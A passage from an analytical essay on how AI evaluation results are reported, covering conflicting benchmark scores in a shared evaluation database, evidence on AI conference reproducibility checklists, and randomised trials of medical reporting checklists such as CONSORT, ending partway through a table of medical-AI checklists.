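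Of the 181 groups in which different organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, 94 (51.9%) had scores that diverged by more than 5% of the scale. The paper also reports that at least one score diverged in 7.2% of all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter. This figure is lower mostly because its denominator is larger, at about 900 pairs (1.8% of 49,865). The 51.9% is the better estimate of how often comparable reports disagree, but it comes from a small and unrepresentative part of the data.

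Some of the disagreement between scores may not be real. In one of the paper's examples, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while another outside organisation, Arcadia Impact, reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two may have tested different models. A manual check found that the software matched 98.3% of model names correctly but only 77.4% of benchmark names. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that confusing two benchmarks would make the disagreement look larger than it is.

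Other gaps probably come from a faulty test setup. QwQ-32B scored 76.4% on MMLU-Pro in one source, 70.4% in another and 12.0% in a third. Most questions on that test have ten options, so the third score is close to what guessing would give, and the setup probably didn't suit the model. Readers who saw only the third source would have badly underestimated the model.

### Why the November figures are lower

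By November 2026 the project's site gave much lower figures, which appear in the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*.

| | June 2026 paper | November 2026 site |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 50,461 | 134,652 |
| At least one required setting missing | 96.5% | 78% |
| Most often missing | Output limit (95.6%), temperature (93.9%) | Output length (77%), decoding settings such as temperature (76%) |
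| Scores diverge between organisations | 51.9% of 181 groups | 21%, number of groups not given |

For missing settings, both the data and the definition changed. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* describes a new rule with eight items, including the harness version, the set of questions used and, for agents, the number of attempts. The rule is less strict than this list suggests, because an entry in any one of several fields is now enough for each item, and some items apply only to certain kinds of test. For example, some harnesses mark multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to each option. Temperature and output length don't matter in such a test, but the June rule would still have counted them as missing.

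A rough calculation suggests that the new rule explains much of the fall. If the June rule still applied and the old records had not changed, the overall figure would fall to 78% only if about a third of the roughly 84,000 new combinations had complete settings. In June, 3.5% of combinations did. The project could measure the new rule's effect by applying the June rule to the November data.

The fall in divergence is harder to explain. The formula and the 5% threshold are the same as in June, so the difference must come from the new data, better matching of names, or a change in which groups count. The site reports divergence across different setups separately, at 475 of 2,761 groups (17%).

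Neither set of figures is a good measure of how reporting has changed over these five months. The EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* sensibly advises people to cite the date of the snapshot they used. Some of the project's pages are out of date. The guide for developers still puts the share of scores with complete setup documentation at about 3%, the same as in the June paper.

### Do fuller records agree more closely?

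Many records in the database lack detail, and different sources often disagree, but the database doesn't show that the missing detail causes the disagreement. The obvious test is to compare how often scores diverge when both organisations recorded their settings and when they didn't. Reuel and colleagues do not report this comparison, and nobody else seems to have published one.

The June data would have been too thin for this test. If the 181 groups were typical, only about six had complete settings. The November data might be enough, but the test would need care. Organisations that keep good records may also use the most common harnesses, so their scores could agree because of the harness. Fuller records could also make disagreement look more common, because the software can tell two setups apart only when the records include the settings.

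The closest evidence is a small experiment in which Batzner and colleagues reran 14 tests from HELM, a harness developed at Stanford, on three older open models. They used HELM's own recipes and compared the mark for each question with HELM's published records. Three tests illustrate what they found:

- On a product-matching test, the two runs had no questions in common. An update to the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows, so the same recipe picked different examples.
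- On a reasoning test, the official answers from one model were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores.
- On a test of factual recall, about 92% of the marks matched. Batzner and colleagues think that randomness in the model's answers could explain the rest.

Results still differed here, despite detailed records and the same recipe. The records made it possible to find the likely cause of the largest differences, which would have been impossible from the average scores alone. Some smaller differences remained unexplained, and Batzner and colleagues note that the records aren't always enough to identify a cause when details of how the model was served are missing.

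Sometimes a fuller record shows that two different scores are consistent. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. For the model Llama 2 7B, one program gives 5.47 and another gives 8.79 on the same text. Both calculate e<sup>(total error ÷ number of units)</sup> with the same total error, but the first counts tokens and the second counts words. A record that names the unit prevents the software from mistaking this difference for a failed replication.

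But for agents, the differences can be real and large. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Batzner and colleagues report scores on it for two Claude models, each run with two programs that supply the tools and instructions.

| Agent program | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |

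Opus 4.5 scores far higher than the other model when both run with Claude Code but lower when both run with CORE-Agent, so someone who saw only one row could draw the wrong conclusion about the other. Naming the program in the record would keep people from comparing one model's result with Claude Code to the other's with CORE-Agent. The scores would agree more closely only if testers chose the same setup, which a shared format does not require.

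### What the software cannot collect

The main defense of manual forms is that software can extract only what somebody has published. The project accepts this limitation. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, it never estimates a missing value and treats an empty field as "a claim not made". That is honest, but the information is still missing. If the vendor of the CV-screening tool never checked whether its test applications were also in the training data, no converter could supply the answer.

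Manual forms and automatic extraction capture different information. A harness log records the temperature and software version, which people rarely copy out by hand. But it doesn't contain the reason for choosing a test, who paid the evaluator, or what result would have changed the company's mind. Audit cards and STREAM ask for this information. Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave out decisions that don't appear in published results, such as trial runs and commitments made before the test. They consider the most pressing gap to be contamination (test questions that leaked into the training data), which their format records only as free text.

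Extraction can also introduce errors. When the converter for one popular harness finds no numerical score for a question, it records zero and marks the answer as wrong, which seems to conflict with the rule against estimating missing values. The benchmark descriptions are checked for factual accuracy but not completeness, so a description could omit a benchmark's main weakness and still pass.

Reuel and colleagues worry that companies will present a high completeness score as evidence of a good test, so they give no grades and set no pass mark. But each model's page has a badge showing the percentage of the model's scores that are documented well enough for someone to rerun the test, and people will probably read it as a grade.

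The project also still needs developers to do some work. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* turns the four signals into a six-point checklist to complete before a launch. It covers the harness and its version, the settings and random seeds, the exact questions and metric, some safety or fairness results, a route to independent testing, and a dated source for every number. Although the project began as an alternative to manual checklists, it now has its own. This one is much shorter, and a developer can complete about half of it by exporting a log.

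## Checklists at AI research conferences

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where reviewers read the full paper before accepting it. AI conferences have required checklists since 2019, long enough to compare papers from before and after. The checklists deal mostly with reproducibility, which is whether other researchers who follow a paper's description would reach the same conclusions. Evaluation Cards began in 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it changes how people test models.

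### The questions

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced its checklist in 2019, along with a policy encouraging authors to share their code and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes all three. Authors had to answer each checklist item with yes, no or not applicable when they submitted a paper and again when they sent in the final version. The items included "Clearly defined error bars" and a description of how they ran their experiments.

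By 2024 the list had grown to cover ethics and social impact. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reprints its 15 questions. Conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, use the Responsible NLP checklist. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) lists its 23 questions.

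| Topic | NeurIPS checklist, 2024 | Responsible NLP checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Does the paper discuss them? | Did you describe them? |
| Uncertainty | Does the paper report error bars or similar information? | Did you report statistics such as error bars, and is it clear whether a result is an average, a maximum or a single run? |
| Computing power | Is there enough detail on hardware, memory and running time to reproduce each experiment? | Did you report the size of the models, the computing budget and the infrastructure? |
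| Paid participants | Does the paper include their instructions and pay? | Did you report how you recruited and paid them, and discuss whether the pay was adequate where they live? |
| Harm | Does the paper discuss possible negative effects on society? | Did you discuss any potential risks? |

NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist and describes it as a way to help authors reflect on their work. *Pix2Fact* (2026), an unrelated paper on image questions, has the official instructions left in its appendix. According to these instructions, the conference will reject a paper without a checklist before review. Authors must justify every answer in a sentence or two. Reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes them with the paper.

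The instructions also let "N/A" mean either that the question does not apply or that the information is not available. A purely mathematical paper and a paper whose authors lost their records could therefore both be marked "N/A" on computing power, and a reader could distinguish them only by the justification.

### Early findings

In 2019, 34% of reviewers said that the checklist answers were useful for evaluating a paper. For 87% of submissions, authors said that they had clearly defined their statistics, but for 36%, they said that error bars did not apply to their results. Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so many of those 36% probably needed error bars.

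Some answers were also doubtful. Authors said they had provided code for about 40% of submissions, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those, which puts the real share at roughly 28%. Some reviewers may have overlooked a link, but whether a paper comes with code is one of the easiest questions on the checklist to answer correctly.

The share of final NeurIPS papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to about 74% in 2019. NeurIPS introduced the code policy and the checklist in the same year, so nobody can separate their effects. Pineau and colleagues wrote that they had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

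Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 submissions to four NLP conferences in 2020 and 2021, which used an earlier checklist. Submissions with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. This doesn't show that the checklist helped, because well-staffed teams may both answer "yes" more often and get more papers accepted, just as they may write longer model cards and get more downloads. Every submission had a checklist, so the study had no comparison group without one.

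Answers to single items were also only weakly related to acceptance. Submissions with a "yes" had an acceptance rate 0.9 percentage points above the average of 39.4%, and those with a "no" were 0.7 points below it. Submissions with "yes" for every item did worse than the trend predicted, and Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of those answers were false. Nearly one in 11 submissions with new data came with an admission that the authors had neither shared the data nor described how they collected it, and reviewers still accepted 28.9% of these.

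Magnusson and colleagues also found that eight of ten items appeared more often in authors' checklist answers than in 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist. But researchers got the 2018 figures by reading the papers, while the later figures came from authors' own answers. Suppose 40% of papers shared code both before and after. If only 71.5% of claims to share code were true, as at NeurIPS, authors' answers would show a rise to 56% even though code sharing had not changed.

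Reviewers at two of the NLP conferences rated the checklist more favorably than NeurIPS reviewers did, with about 60% finding it somewhat useful and 17% very useful. The results aren't directly comparable because the NeurIPS question had different answer options, including one for reviewers who had not read the checklist.

### Eleven years of papers

A study published in June 2026 avoided authors' own answers by having a language model read the papers. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, collected all 56,800 main-track papers from five leading conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS) between 2014 and 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 52,328 of them as reporting experiments. For each one, it also gave a yes or no on seven items, with a supporting quotation:

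- pseudocode (an outline of the method in simplified code)
- a link to the program code
- public data
- how the authors split the data for training and testing
- the hardware
- the software, with version numbers
- the settings of the experiment

The share of papers that documented at least five of the seven rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024. The share linking to code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share using public data rose from 68% to 91%.

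NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI in 2021, and ICML in 2023. ICLR introduced only an optional statement, in 2022. For each item at each conference, Coakley and colleagues fitted one trend line to the years before the change and another to the years after. They reasoned that an effective checklist would make the second line steeper. The table gives the slopes in percentage points per year, with 2019 as the dividing year for all five conferences combined.

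| Item | All five, before 2019 | All five, from 2019 | NeurIPS, before 2019 | NeurIPS, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Code | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Public data | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Data splits | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Hardware | 0.5 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 11.7 |
| Software | −0.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Experiment settings | 1.2 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 3.1 |

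In 15 of the 35 comparisons (seven items at five conferences), the slope was higher after the checklist was introduced. If checklists made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, 15 or more would be higher 84% of the time (p = 0.84). Coakley and colleagues found no statistical evidence that the checklists sped up the improvement. Code sharing, the largest change, was already rising by more than four points a year before any of these conferences had a checklist.

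Hardware was the exception, with a slope that rose at all five conferences and went from under one point a year to almost 12 at NeurIPS. One would expect a reminder to help with hardware, because reporting it takes a sentence and authors have little other reason to think of it. They have other reasons to share code, such as getting people to use their method. But the hardware slope also rose a little at ICLR, whose optional statement did not ask about hardware, so something else probably contributed. AI research was using far more computing power by then, which may have made people more interested in hardware.

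### How far the conclusion holds

Once 85% of papers report an item, reporting can't keep rising by four points a year, whatever the checklist asks. This limit affects public data most, and probably the experiment settings, which about three quarters of the papers in an early sample already described. Leaving out both items still gives 12 rises in 25 comparisons, which is no better than chance.

In nine of the 35 pairs, the conference's checklist didn't ask for the item that the study measured, such as pseudocode at NeurIPS. The slope rose in 12 of the other 26, so excluding those nine doesn't make the checklists look effective either.

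A more serious problem is that the study compares only slopes, so it would miss a one-time jump in reporting. A new requirement is likely to cause such a jump, since authors can comply immediately. Suppose that 40%, 45% and 50% of papers report an item in the three years before a checklist, and 65%, 70% and 75% in the three years after. The slope is five points a year in both periods, so the comparison would show no improvement, although reporting rose ten points more than usual in the year the checklist began.

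The coin-toss test is limited too, because it counts only the direction of a change. The large increase in hardware reporting at NeurIPS counts the same as the change at ICLR from −0.38 to −0.01 for public data. The test also needs 23 rises out of 35 to reach the usual threshold for significance, so it could easily miss the effect of a checklist that improved only two or three items.

The comparisons aren't independent either. An author who reports the hardware probably reports the software too, and many people submit to several of these conferences. If the 35 comparisons carried only as much information as seven independent ones, five or more rises out of seven would happen by chance 23% of the time. The "before" period at ICML also runs to 2022, and by then many ICML authors had probably been filling in the NeurIPS checklist for years. If they reported the same details in their ICML papers,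 the ICML comparison would understate the effect.

Coakley and colleagues also say they could not control for where authors chose to submit. If people who dislike paperwork moved away from NeurIPS, its papers would look better without anyone changing their habits, and the checklist would look more effective than it was. Ceiling effects and shared authors make it look less effective.

Finally, the coding is yes or no. A link to half of the code counts the same as a link to a complete, well-documented program, and nobody checked whether the links worked, so the coding would not detect a checklist that led authors to share better code. In a hand check of 160 papers, the language model was right 97.5% of the time on hardware but only 80% on experiment settings. The hardware result may also be flawed because NeurIPS now publishes the completed checklist with the paper. If the model read the checklist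 too, it may have mistaken an answer there for a description in the paper.

The study is good evidence that checklists were not the main cause of the long rise in documentation. It is much weaker evidence that they had no effect, particularly at NeurIPS, where five of the seven slopes went up. A randomised trial, like those medical journals have run on their reporting checklists, would be a better test. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process, so it could test a new checklist question the same way.

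### Whether sharing code makes results reproducible

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers that others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. They didn't try to reproduce any of the 56,800 papers. The estimate rests on an earlier study by Gundersen and others, who succeeded with six of seven papers that shared code and data (86%) and five of 15 that shared only data (33%). In 2024, 64% of papers with experiments had both and 27% had public data only, so the calculation is:

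0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

The same sum for 2014, with 11% and 57%, gives 28%.

Those rates come from only 22 papers. The 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 97% for papers with code and 15% to 58% for those without. The estimate for 2024 would be about 35% if both rates were at the bottom of their ranges and about 78% if both were at the top. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed (six of seven papers with code, five of 15 without) would occur about 6% of the time.

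The estimate also counts every paper with private data as not reproducible, although nobody knows how many of them could be reproduced. Such papers fell from 32% to 9% of the total, which accounts for part of the rise. Without them, the estimate rises from about 42% to 70%, a large increase but well short of the doubling that Coakley and colleagues report.

The biggest assumption is that the 86% applies to everyone who shares code. Only 13% of authors shared code in 2014, and they may have been more careful than the 69% who did so in 2024. Shared code also doesn't always run. Coakley and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could run the code from only 48.3% of the 601 computer science papers that shared it.

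Researchers can sometimes reproduce a paper without its code. Edward Raff tried to implement the methods of 255 papers from scratch and reproduced 63.5% of them, almost twice the 33% that Gundersen's team managed without code. Pineau and colleagues point out that Raff succeeded with 85% of the papers whose authors helped and 4% of those whose authors did not reply. This suggests that papers often leave out something essential that their authors know, though it could also mean that authors with sound results are more willing to answer emails. The evidence for sharing code is better than the evidence for checklists, so a conference that wants reproducible papers should probably put more effort into getting code that runs.

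### Box-ticking at EMNLP 2025

EMNLP, a large NLP conference, published the completed Responsible NLP checklists of its 2025 papers. In August 2026, Jinnath and Zhao analysed the 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers (23 questions each). In the main track, 57.8% of the answers were "yes", 11.3% "no" and 30.9% "not applicable".

Authors who answer "no" are supposed to explain why or supply the missing information. Jinnath and Zhao classed any reason of ten words or fewer as poor, and 44.9% of the 2,074 reasons in the main track fell into that group. Of these, 213 (about 10% of all the reasons) were empty and 721 were short.

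A short reason can be good. In their appendix, Jinnath and Zhao give an example of a proper explanation for not discussing a licence, which is that the material was used under its original licence. Their example is eight words long, so it would fail their own word-count test. A long answer can also be useless, so the 44.9% could be too high or too low, while the 10% is a safe minimum for bad answers. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that word count is a basic measure and would like people to check the reasons by hand.

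They also looked for contradictions, such as authors saying that they had not used or created any data, code or models but had documented them. The paper's summary gives the share of checklists with such a contradiction as 6%, but the detailed results give 281 of 1,809 main-track papers (15.5%) and 18.1% in Findings, the conference's second track. The higher figures are probably right, since the 281 comes with a breakdown by section. A careful author could still produce a contradiction. Someone who used an existing dataset but made nothing new might answer "no" to the general question and then truthfully say that the paper cites the dataset's creators.

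The claim that 53% of authors dismissed the risks of their work is too strong. The question is whether the paper discusses potential risks, and authors answered "no" for only 223 main-track papers (12%). The rest of the 53% must be mostly "not applicable", which authors don't have to explain. That is a fair answer for some papers, such as one on the grammar of a dead language, but it is hard to believe for two in five papers at a conference where many people work on large language models. The form makes the question easy to avoid, which may be a bigger problem than authors' attitudes to risk.

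The "yes" answers may be no better. Authors have to name the section of the paper that supports each one, and 132 checklists in the main track cited the same few sections repeatedly. In some papers, the section cited for risks discussed only technical limitations. Jinnath and Zhao did not count how often this happened, so the number of wrong "yes" answers is unknown.

They recommend that the form disable follow-up questions after a "no", reject blank explanations and set a minimum word count. Disabling the questions would prevent contradictory answers with very little effort. A minimum word count would raise scores on their measure, but authors could meet it by padding.

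### A language model that checks the answers

NeurIPS tested a checklist assistant in 2024. Authors could upload a draft with its completed checklist, and OpenAI's GPT-4 compared each answer with the paper's text and suggested improvements. Reviewers did not see the results. Goldberg and colleagues recruited volunteers shortly before the deadline and received 234 submissions to the assistant, covering 184 papers, about 1% of the 17,491 that the conference received that year.

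The assistant marked between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers on every checklist as needing improvement, and it marked 12 or more for over half of the submissions. With so many answers marked, the feedback doesn't help an author decide what to fix first.

Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change their paper or checklist. Their expectations had been higher. Among the 52 responses that described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness. In one case GPT-4 mistook a thought experiment for a real one and asked for details of the setup. The authors had volunteered to try the assistant, and most users didn't answer the second survey, so both percentages are probably too high.

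Fourteen authors said they would write better justifications on the checklist, and only six said they would add details about their experiments, data or computing power. Authors uploaded the same paper twice in 40 cases, and in 39 of these they had rewritten at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length. The longer justifications would have scored well on Jinnath and Zhao's word count, but nobody knows whether the papers improved. Without a comparison group, the trial can't show how many of the changes authors would have made anyway.

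The assistant was also easy to fool. *Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, a later summary of the trial by Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, reports that rewriting the justifications could raise its scores on 14 of the 15 questions without any change to the paper. Today's models read papers much better than GPT-4 did and would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would also write more convincing justifications for authors who wanted to cheat. Goldberg and colleagues think the tool should help authors, not replace human reviewers.

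Even a perfect assistant of this kind could only compare the checklist with the paper. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), a position paper, argues that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution". Someone who invented their results could still describe the error bars in full, and the assistant would find nothing wrong. The actual assistant also ignored external links, so it could not look at code posted elsewhere.

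Running the experiment again is a much better check but takes far more resources. In the 2019 challenge, volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 of the roughly 1,400 accepted papers, often as coursework, and the organisers reviewed 84 reports. Some papers' experiments needed more computing power than any volunteer had.

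## Reporting checklists in medicine, including trials of medical AI

Medical journals have tested their reporting checklists in randomised trials, which nobody seems to have done for the AI conference checklists. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which lists what the report of a randomised trial should contain. Researchers and journal editors published it in 1996 because many reports left out basic facts about how the trial had been run. Hundreds of similar guidelines for other kinds of study have followed. Most have never been tested to see whether they work, but researchers have been testing CONSORT for thirty years.

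### What a CONSORT report contains

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version of the checklist, which has 30 items and replaces the 2010 version. The table shows how some of the items would apply to a trial in which a hospital randomly assigns 1,000 patients to have their chest X-rays read either by a doctor alone or by a doctor who also sees an AI program's opinion.

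| Item | What the report should contain | For the X-ray trial |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | How the researchers decided on the number of patients | The smallest difference in missed cancers that 1,000 patients could reveal |
| Sequence generation | Who produced the random order, and how | A statistician used a computer program |
| Allocation concealment | How the researchers hid each assignment until the patient had joined | A central computer revealed it after enrolment |
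| Blinding | Who did not know which group a patient was in | The specialists who confirmed each diagnosis |
| Missing data (new) | How the analysis dealt with them | The researchers counted patients who never returned as having no diagnosis |
| Conflicts of interest (new) | The authors' financial and other interests | Two authors own shares in the software company |

The 2025 version has seven new items. Two are in the table, and the other five cover data sharing, how patients were involved in the research, which hospitals and staff could take part, how the researchers looked for harms, and how they delivered the treatment in practice. Three items changed, and the item on generalisability became part of the one on limitations. To choose the changes, the developers surveyed 317 people in three rounds and then held a two-day meeting of 30 experts. They say that CONSORT is not meant for assessing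 the quality of a trial.

### Journals that endorse CONSORT

The first way to test the checklist was to compare journals. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises the team's review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The review combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, and mainly compared journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that don't. Endorsement may mean only that a journal's instructions to authors recommend the checklist.

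The results are relative risks. A relative risk of 1.81 for allocation concealment means that if 30% of the reports in other journals described it, about 54% of those in endorsing journals would (30% × 1.81).

| Item | Relative risk | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 |
| Sample size | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 |
| Sequence generation | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 |
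| Scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| Description of the treatments | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Who could take part | 0.95 | 0.56 to 1.62 |

Of the 27 outcomes that Turner and colleagues examined, 25 favoured journals that endorse CONSORT, but only five of these differences were statistically significant: the first four in the table and a total score. The CONSORT 2025 statement cites the 25 without mentioning that only five were significant, though it acknowledges that nobody can prove the checklist caused the difference.

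This pattern is what one would expect if checklists work as reminders, as with hardware in AI papers. Any author would describe the drug without being prompted, but authors can easily forget to explain who kept the list of random assignments.

None of the evaluations was a randomised trial, so the endorsing journals may just attract more careful authors or have stricter editors. Three of the review's five authors had also led the development of CONSORT, and a fourth worked for the CONSORT group. But endorsement is a weak measure, so the comparison could understate what a well-enforced checklist would do.

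Later studies are no more decisive. *Poor reporting quality of randomized controlled trials comparing treatments of COVID-19* examined trials from the pandemic's first year and found more complete reports in journals that endorse CONSORT, but the link weakened after adjustment for other factors. Reports that mentioned CONSORT remained more complete, perhaps because authors who know the checklist are more careful anyway. Stevens and others reviewed nine guidelines and reached no firm conclusion about whether endorsement helps, according to *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research*.

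In the largest recent count, *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025), a small OpenAI model checked 21,041 trial reports against the 2010 checklist. The average share of items reported was 27% for trials published before 1990, 34% in the 1990s and 57% from 2010 to 2024. As with the conference papers, the rise alone doesn't show what caused it. Only 16% of the reports described how the researchers concealed the allocation, though the true figure is probably a little higher because the model tended to miss items that were there. The share of items reported ranged from 35% in pharmacology to 63% in urology and nephrology, which suggests that a field's habits matter a good deal even when everyone has the same checklist.

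### Trials of asking for the form

The largest randomised trial tested a policy of requiring a checklist without comparing the answers with the manuscript. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) worked with the journal PLOS ONE and the ARRIVE checklist for animal experiments. They randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts, and for half of them the journal told the authors to complete the checklist and give the page on which each item appeared. Trained assessors who didn't know which group a paper was in then scored the 672 papers that the journal accepted.

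The trial's main measure was whether a paper met all 38 parts of the checklist, and no paper in either group did. This was a poor measure because the typical paper met fewer than half of the parts, so a modest improvement would not have shown up. The median paper reported 39.5% of the relevant parts with the form and 36.8% without it. The only part that improved significantly was the description of how the animals lived, such as their food, light and temperature, which 74% of papers included with the form and 52% without it.

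The full results suggest a small but broad benefit. Reporting was higher in the checklist group on 29 of the 38 parts, lower on six and the same on three, with an average gain of about 2.5 percentage points. Hair and colleagues reasonably concluded that this gain was not worth the burden on authors. The form also added about three days to the median time manuscripts spent in the editorial office.

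In *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (2016), Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues offered authors revising papers for 46 journals a checklist tailored to their kind of trial. The control group got only a tool for drawing a diagram of how patients moved through the trial. Authors with the checklist reported 51% of the assessed items and those without it 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had to drop 127 of the 324 manuscripts, mostly because the studies were not randomised trials. Nearly a quarter of the remaining authors picked the wrong extension of CONSORT or missed one they needed, which would limit the benefit of a tailored checklist.

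Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, started earlier, giving authors a template with the checklist items already under each heading. The control group got advice on which guideline to use. Only 37 of the 130 authors who joined sent back a finished manuscript. The template group reported 57% of items and the control group 50%. This difference is encouraging but far too imprecise to rely on.

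The idea had worked under controlled conditions. Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool*, asked masters and doctoral students to write up parts of real trials from their protocols within four hours. Sections written with the tool scored 2.1 points higher on a ten-point scale than sections written without it. Students given four hours for the task will probably follow a template more closely than doctors writing at weekends.

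In two trials, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023, *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*) emailed peer reviewers a list of the ten most important and poorly reported items and asked them to check for each one. The reminders did not make the published papers more complete. The reviewers may have been too busy, or they may have asked for changes that the authors did not make.

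### Trials of having someone check

In *Statistical reviewers improve reporting in biomedical articles* (2007), Cobo and others describe a test at the Spanish journal Medicina Clínica. Suggesting a checklist to the ordinary reviewers had no significant effect (a gain of 0.9 on the study's quality scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 2.1). Adding a statistician as a reviewer raised the score by 5.5.

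*Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) tested an extra review in which a senior statistician checked manuscripts against the relevant reporting checklist and wrote to the authors about everything that was missing. The researchers randomly assigned 92 papers, 51 of them to the extra review. Overall quality on a five-point scale rose by 0.25 points more in that group than in the control group, narrowly missing statistical significance (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.54). Of the papers with the extra review, 43% improved, compared with 20% of the others. Four control papers also got the extra review by mistake, and counting them according to the review they received raises the difference to 0.33 points, which is statistically significant.

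Speich and colleagues overstate this result by calling it a strong improvement. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled the two studies from Medicina Clínica and found no clear effect of checklists. That conclusion is too pessimistic, because the pooled figure combines a trial in which reviewers only received a suggestion with one in which an expert did the checking.

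The best test of checking completed checklists against manuscripts is a small study, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020). It covered 24 manuscripts at the journal BMJ Open, each with a completed CONSORT checklist. For 12 manuscripts, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well compared the checklist with the manuscript on eight core items. He then sent the authors precise requests, such as to name the method used to generate the random sequence, with an example of a good answer. The other 12 went through ordinary peer review.

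At the start, the manuscripts adequately reported an average of 4.6 of the eight items, even though every author had filled in the form. After revision, the average was 7.0 in the checked group and 5.7 in the control group. The difference, adjusted for starting scores, was 1.43 items (confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58).

The journal rejected six of the 24 manuscripts, so these had no revised version to score. Blanco and colleagues gave each rejected paper a score of eight minus its starting score, so a paper that had reported two items counted as if it had reported six. They argue that rejecting a poor report is a kind of editorial success, but this is an odd way to measure completeness. This scoring doesn't seem to have produced the effect, since the difference was larger (1.75 items) among the 18 revised papers. Six of the nine revised papers in the checked group reached the maximum score.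 The only control paper with the maximum score had started with it.

The table compares the trials by the share of checklist items that the papers reported. It omits the trial by Cobo and colleagues because that trial used a different scale.

| What the researchers added | Trial | Papers scored | With | Without | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compulsory form that nobody checked | Hair and colleagues | 672 | 39.5% | 36.8% | 2.7 (not given) |
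| A tailored checklist during revision | Hopewell and colleagues | 197 | 51% | 47% | 4 (−2 to 10) |
| A writing template | Struthers and colleagues | 37 | 57% | 50% | 7 (−5 to 18) |
| A reminder to reviewers, trial results | Speich and colleagues | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| A reminder to reviewers, trial protocols | Speich and colleagues | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |
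| An expert who checked the form and wrote to the authors | Blanco and colleagues | 24 | 88% | 71% | 18 after adjustment (4 to 32) |

All the differences are positive, so asking authors to complete a checklist probably helps a little. Checking their compliance appears to help several times as much, but this evidence comes from one trial of 24 manuscripts at one journal, and the journals, guidelines and items differed between trials. A trial that randomly assigned authors to no form, an unchecked form or a checked form would test this directly. Blanco and colleagues also cite observational evidence from a dental journal, where reporting improved remarkably after its editors began checking compliance themselves.

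Journals have been slow to pay for checking. The student took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript to check only eight items. PLOS ONE was publishing about 5,000 animal studies a year at the time of Hair's trial, so checking them all this way would have taken about 7,250 hours, a year's work for roughly four full-time staff. An unchecked form costs a journal almost nothing, which may explain why so many journals have chosen one.

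### Checklists for medical AI

CONSORT was written for treatments such as drugs, which don't change from patient to patient. An AI program may get an update halfway through a trial or fail on a blurred image. Three newer checklists cover such problems.

| Checklist | Kind of study | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials of an AI tool | The version of the program; how the researchers handled poor or missing inputs; an analysis of its errors, or a reason for not doing one |
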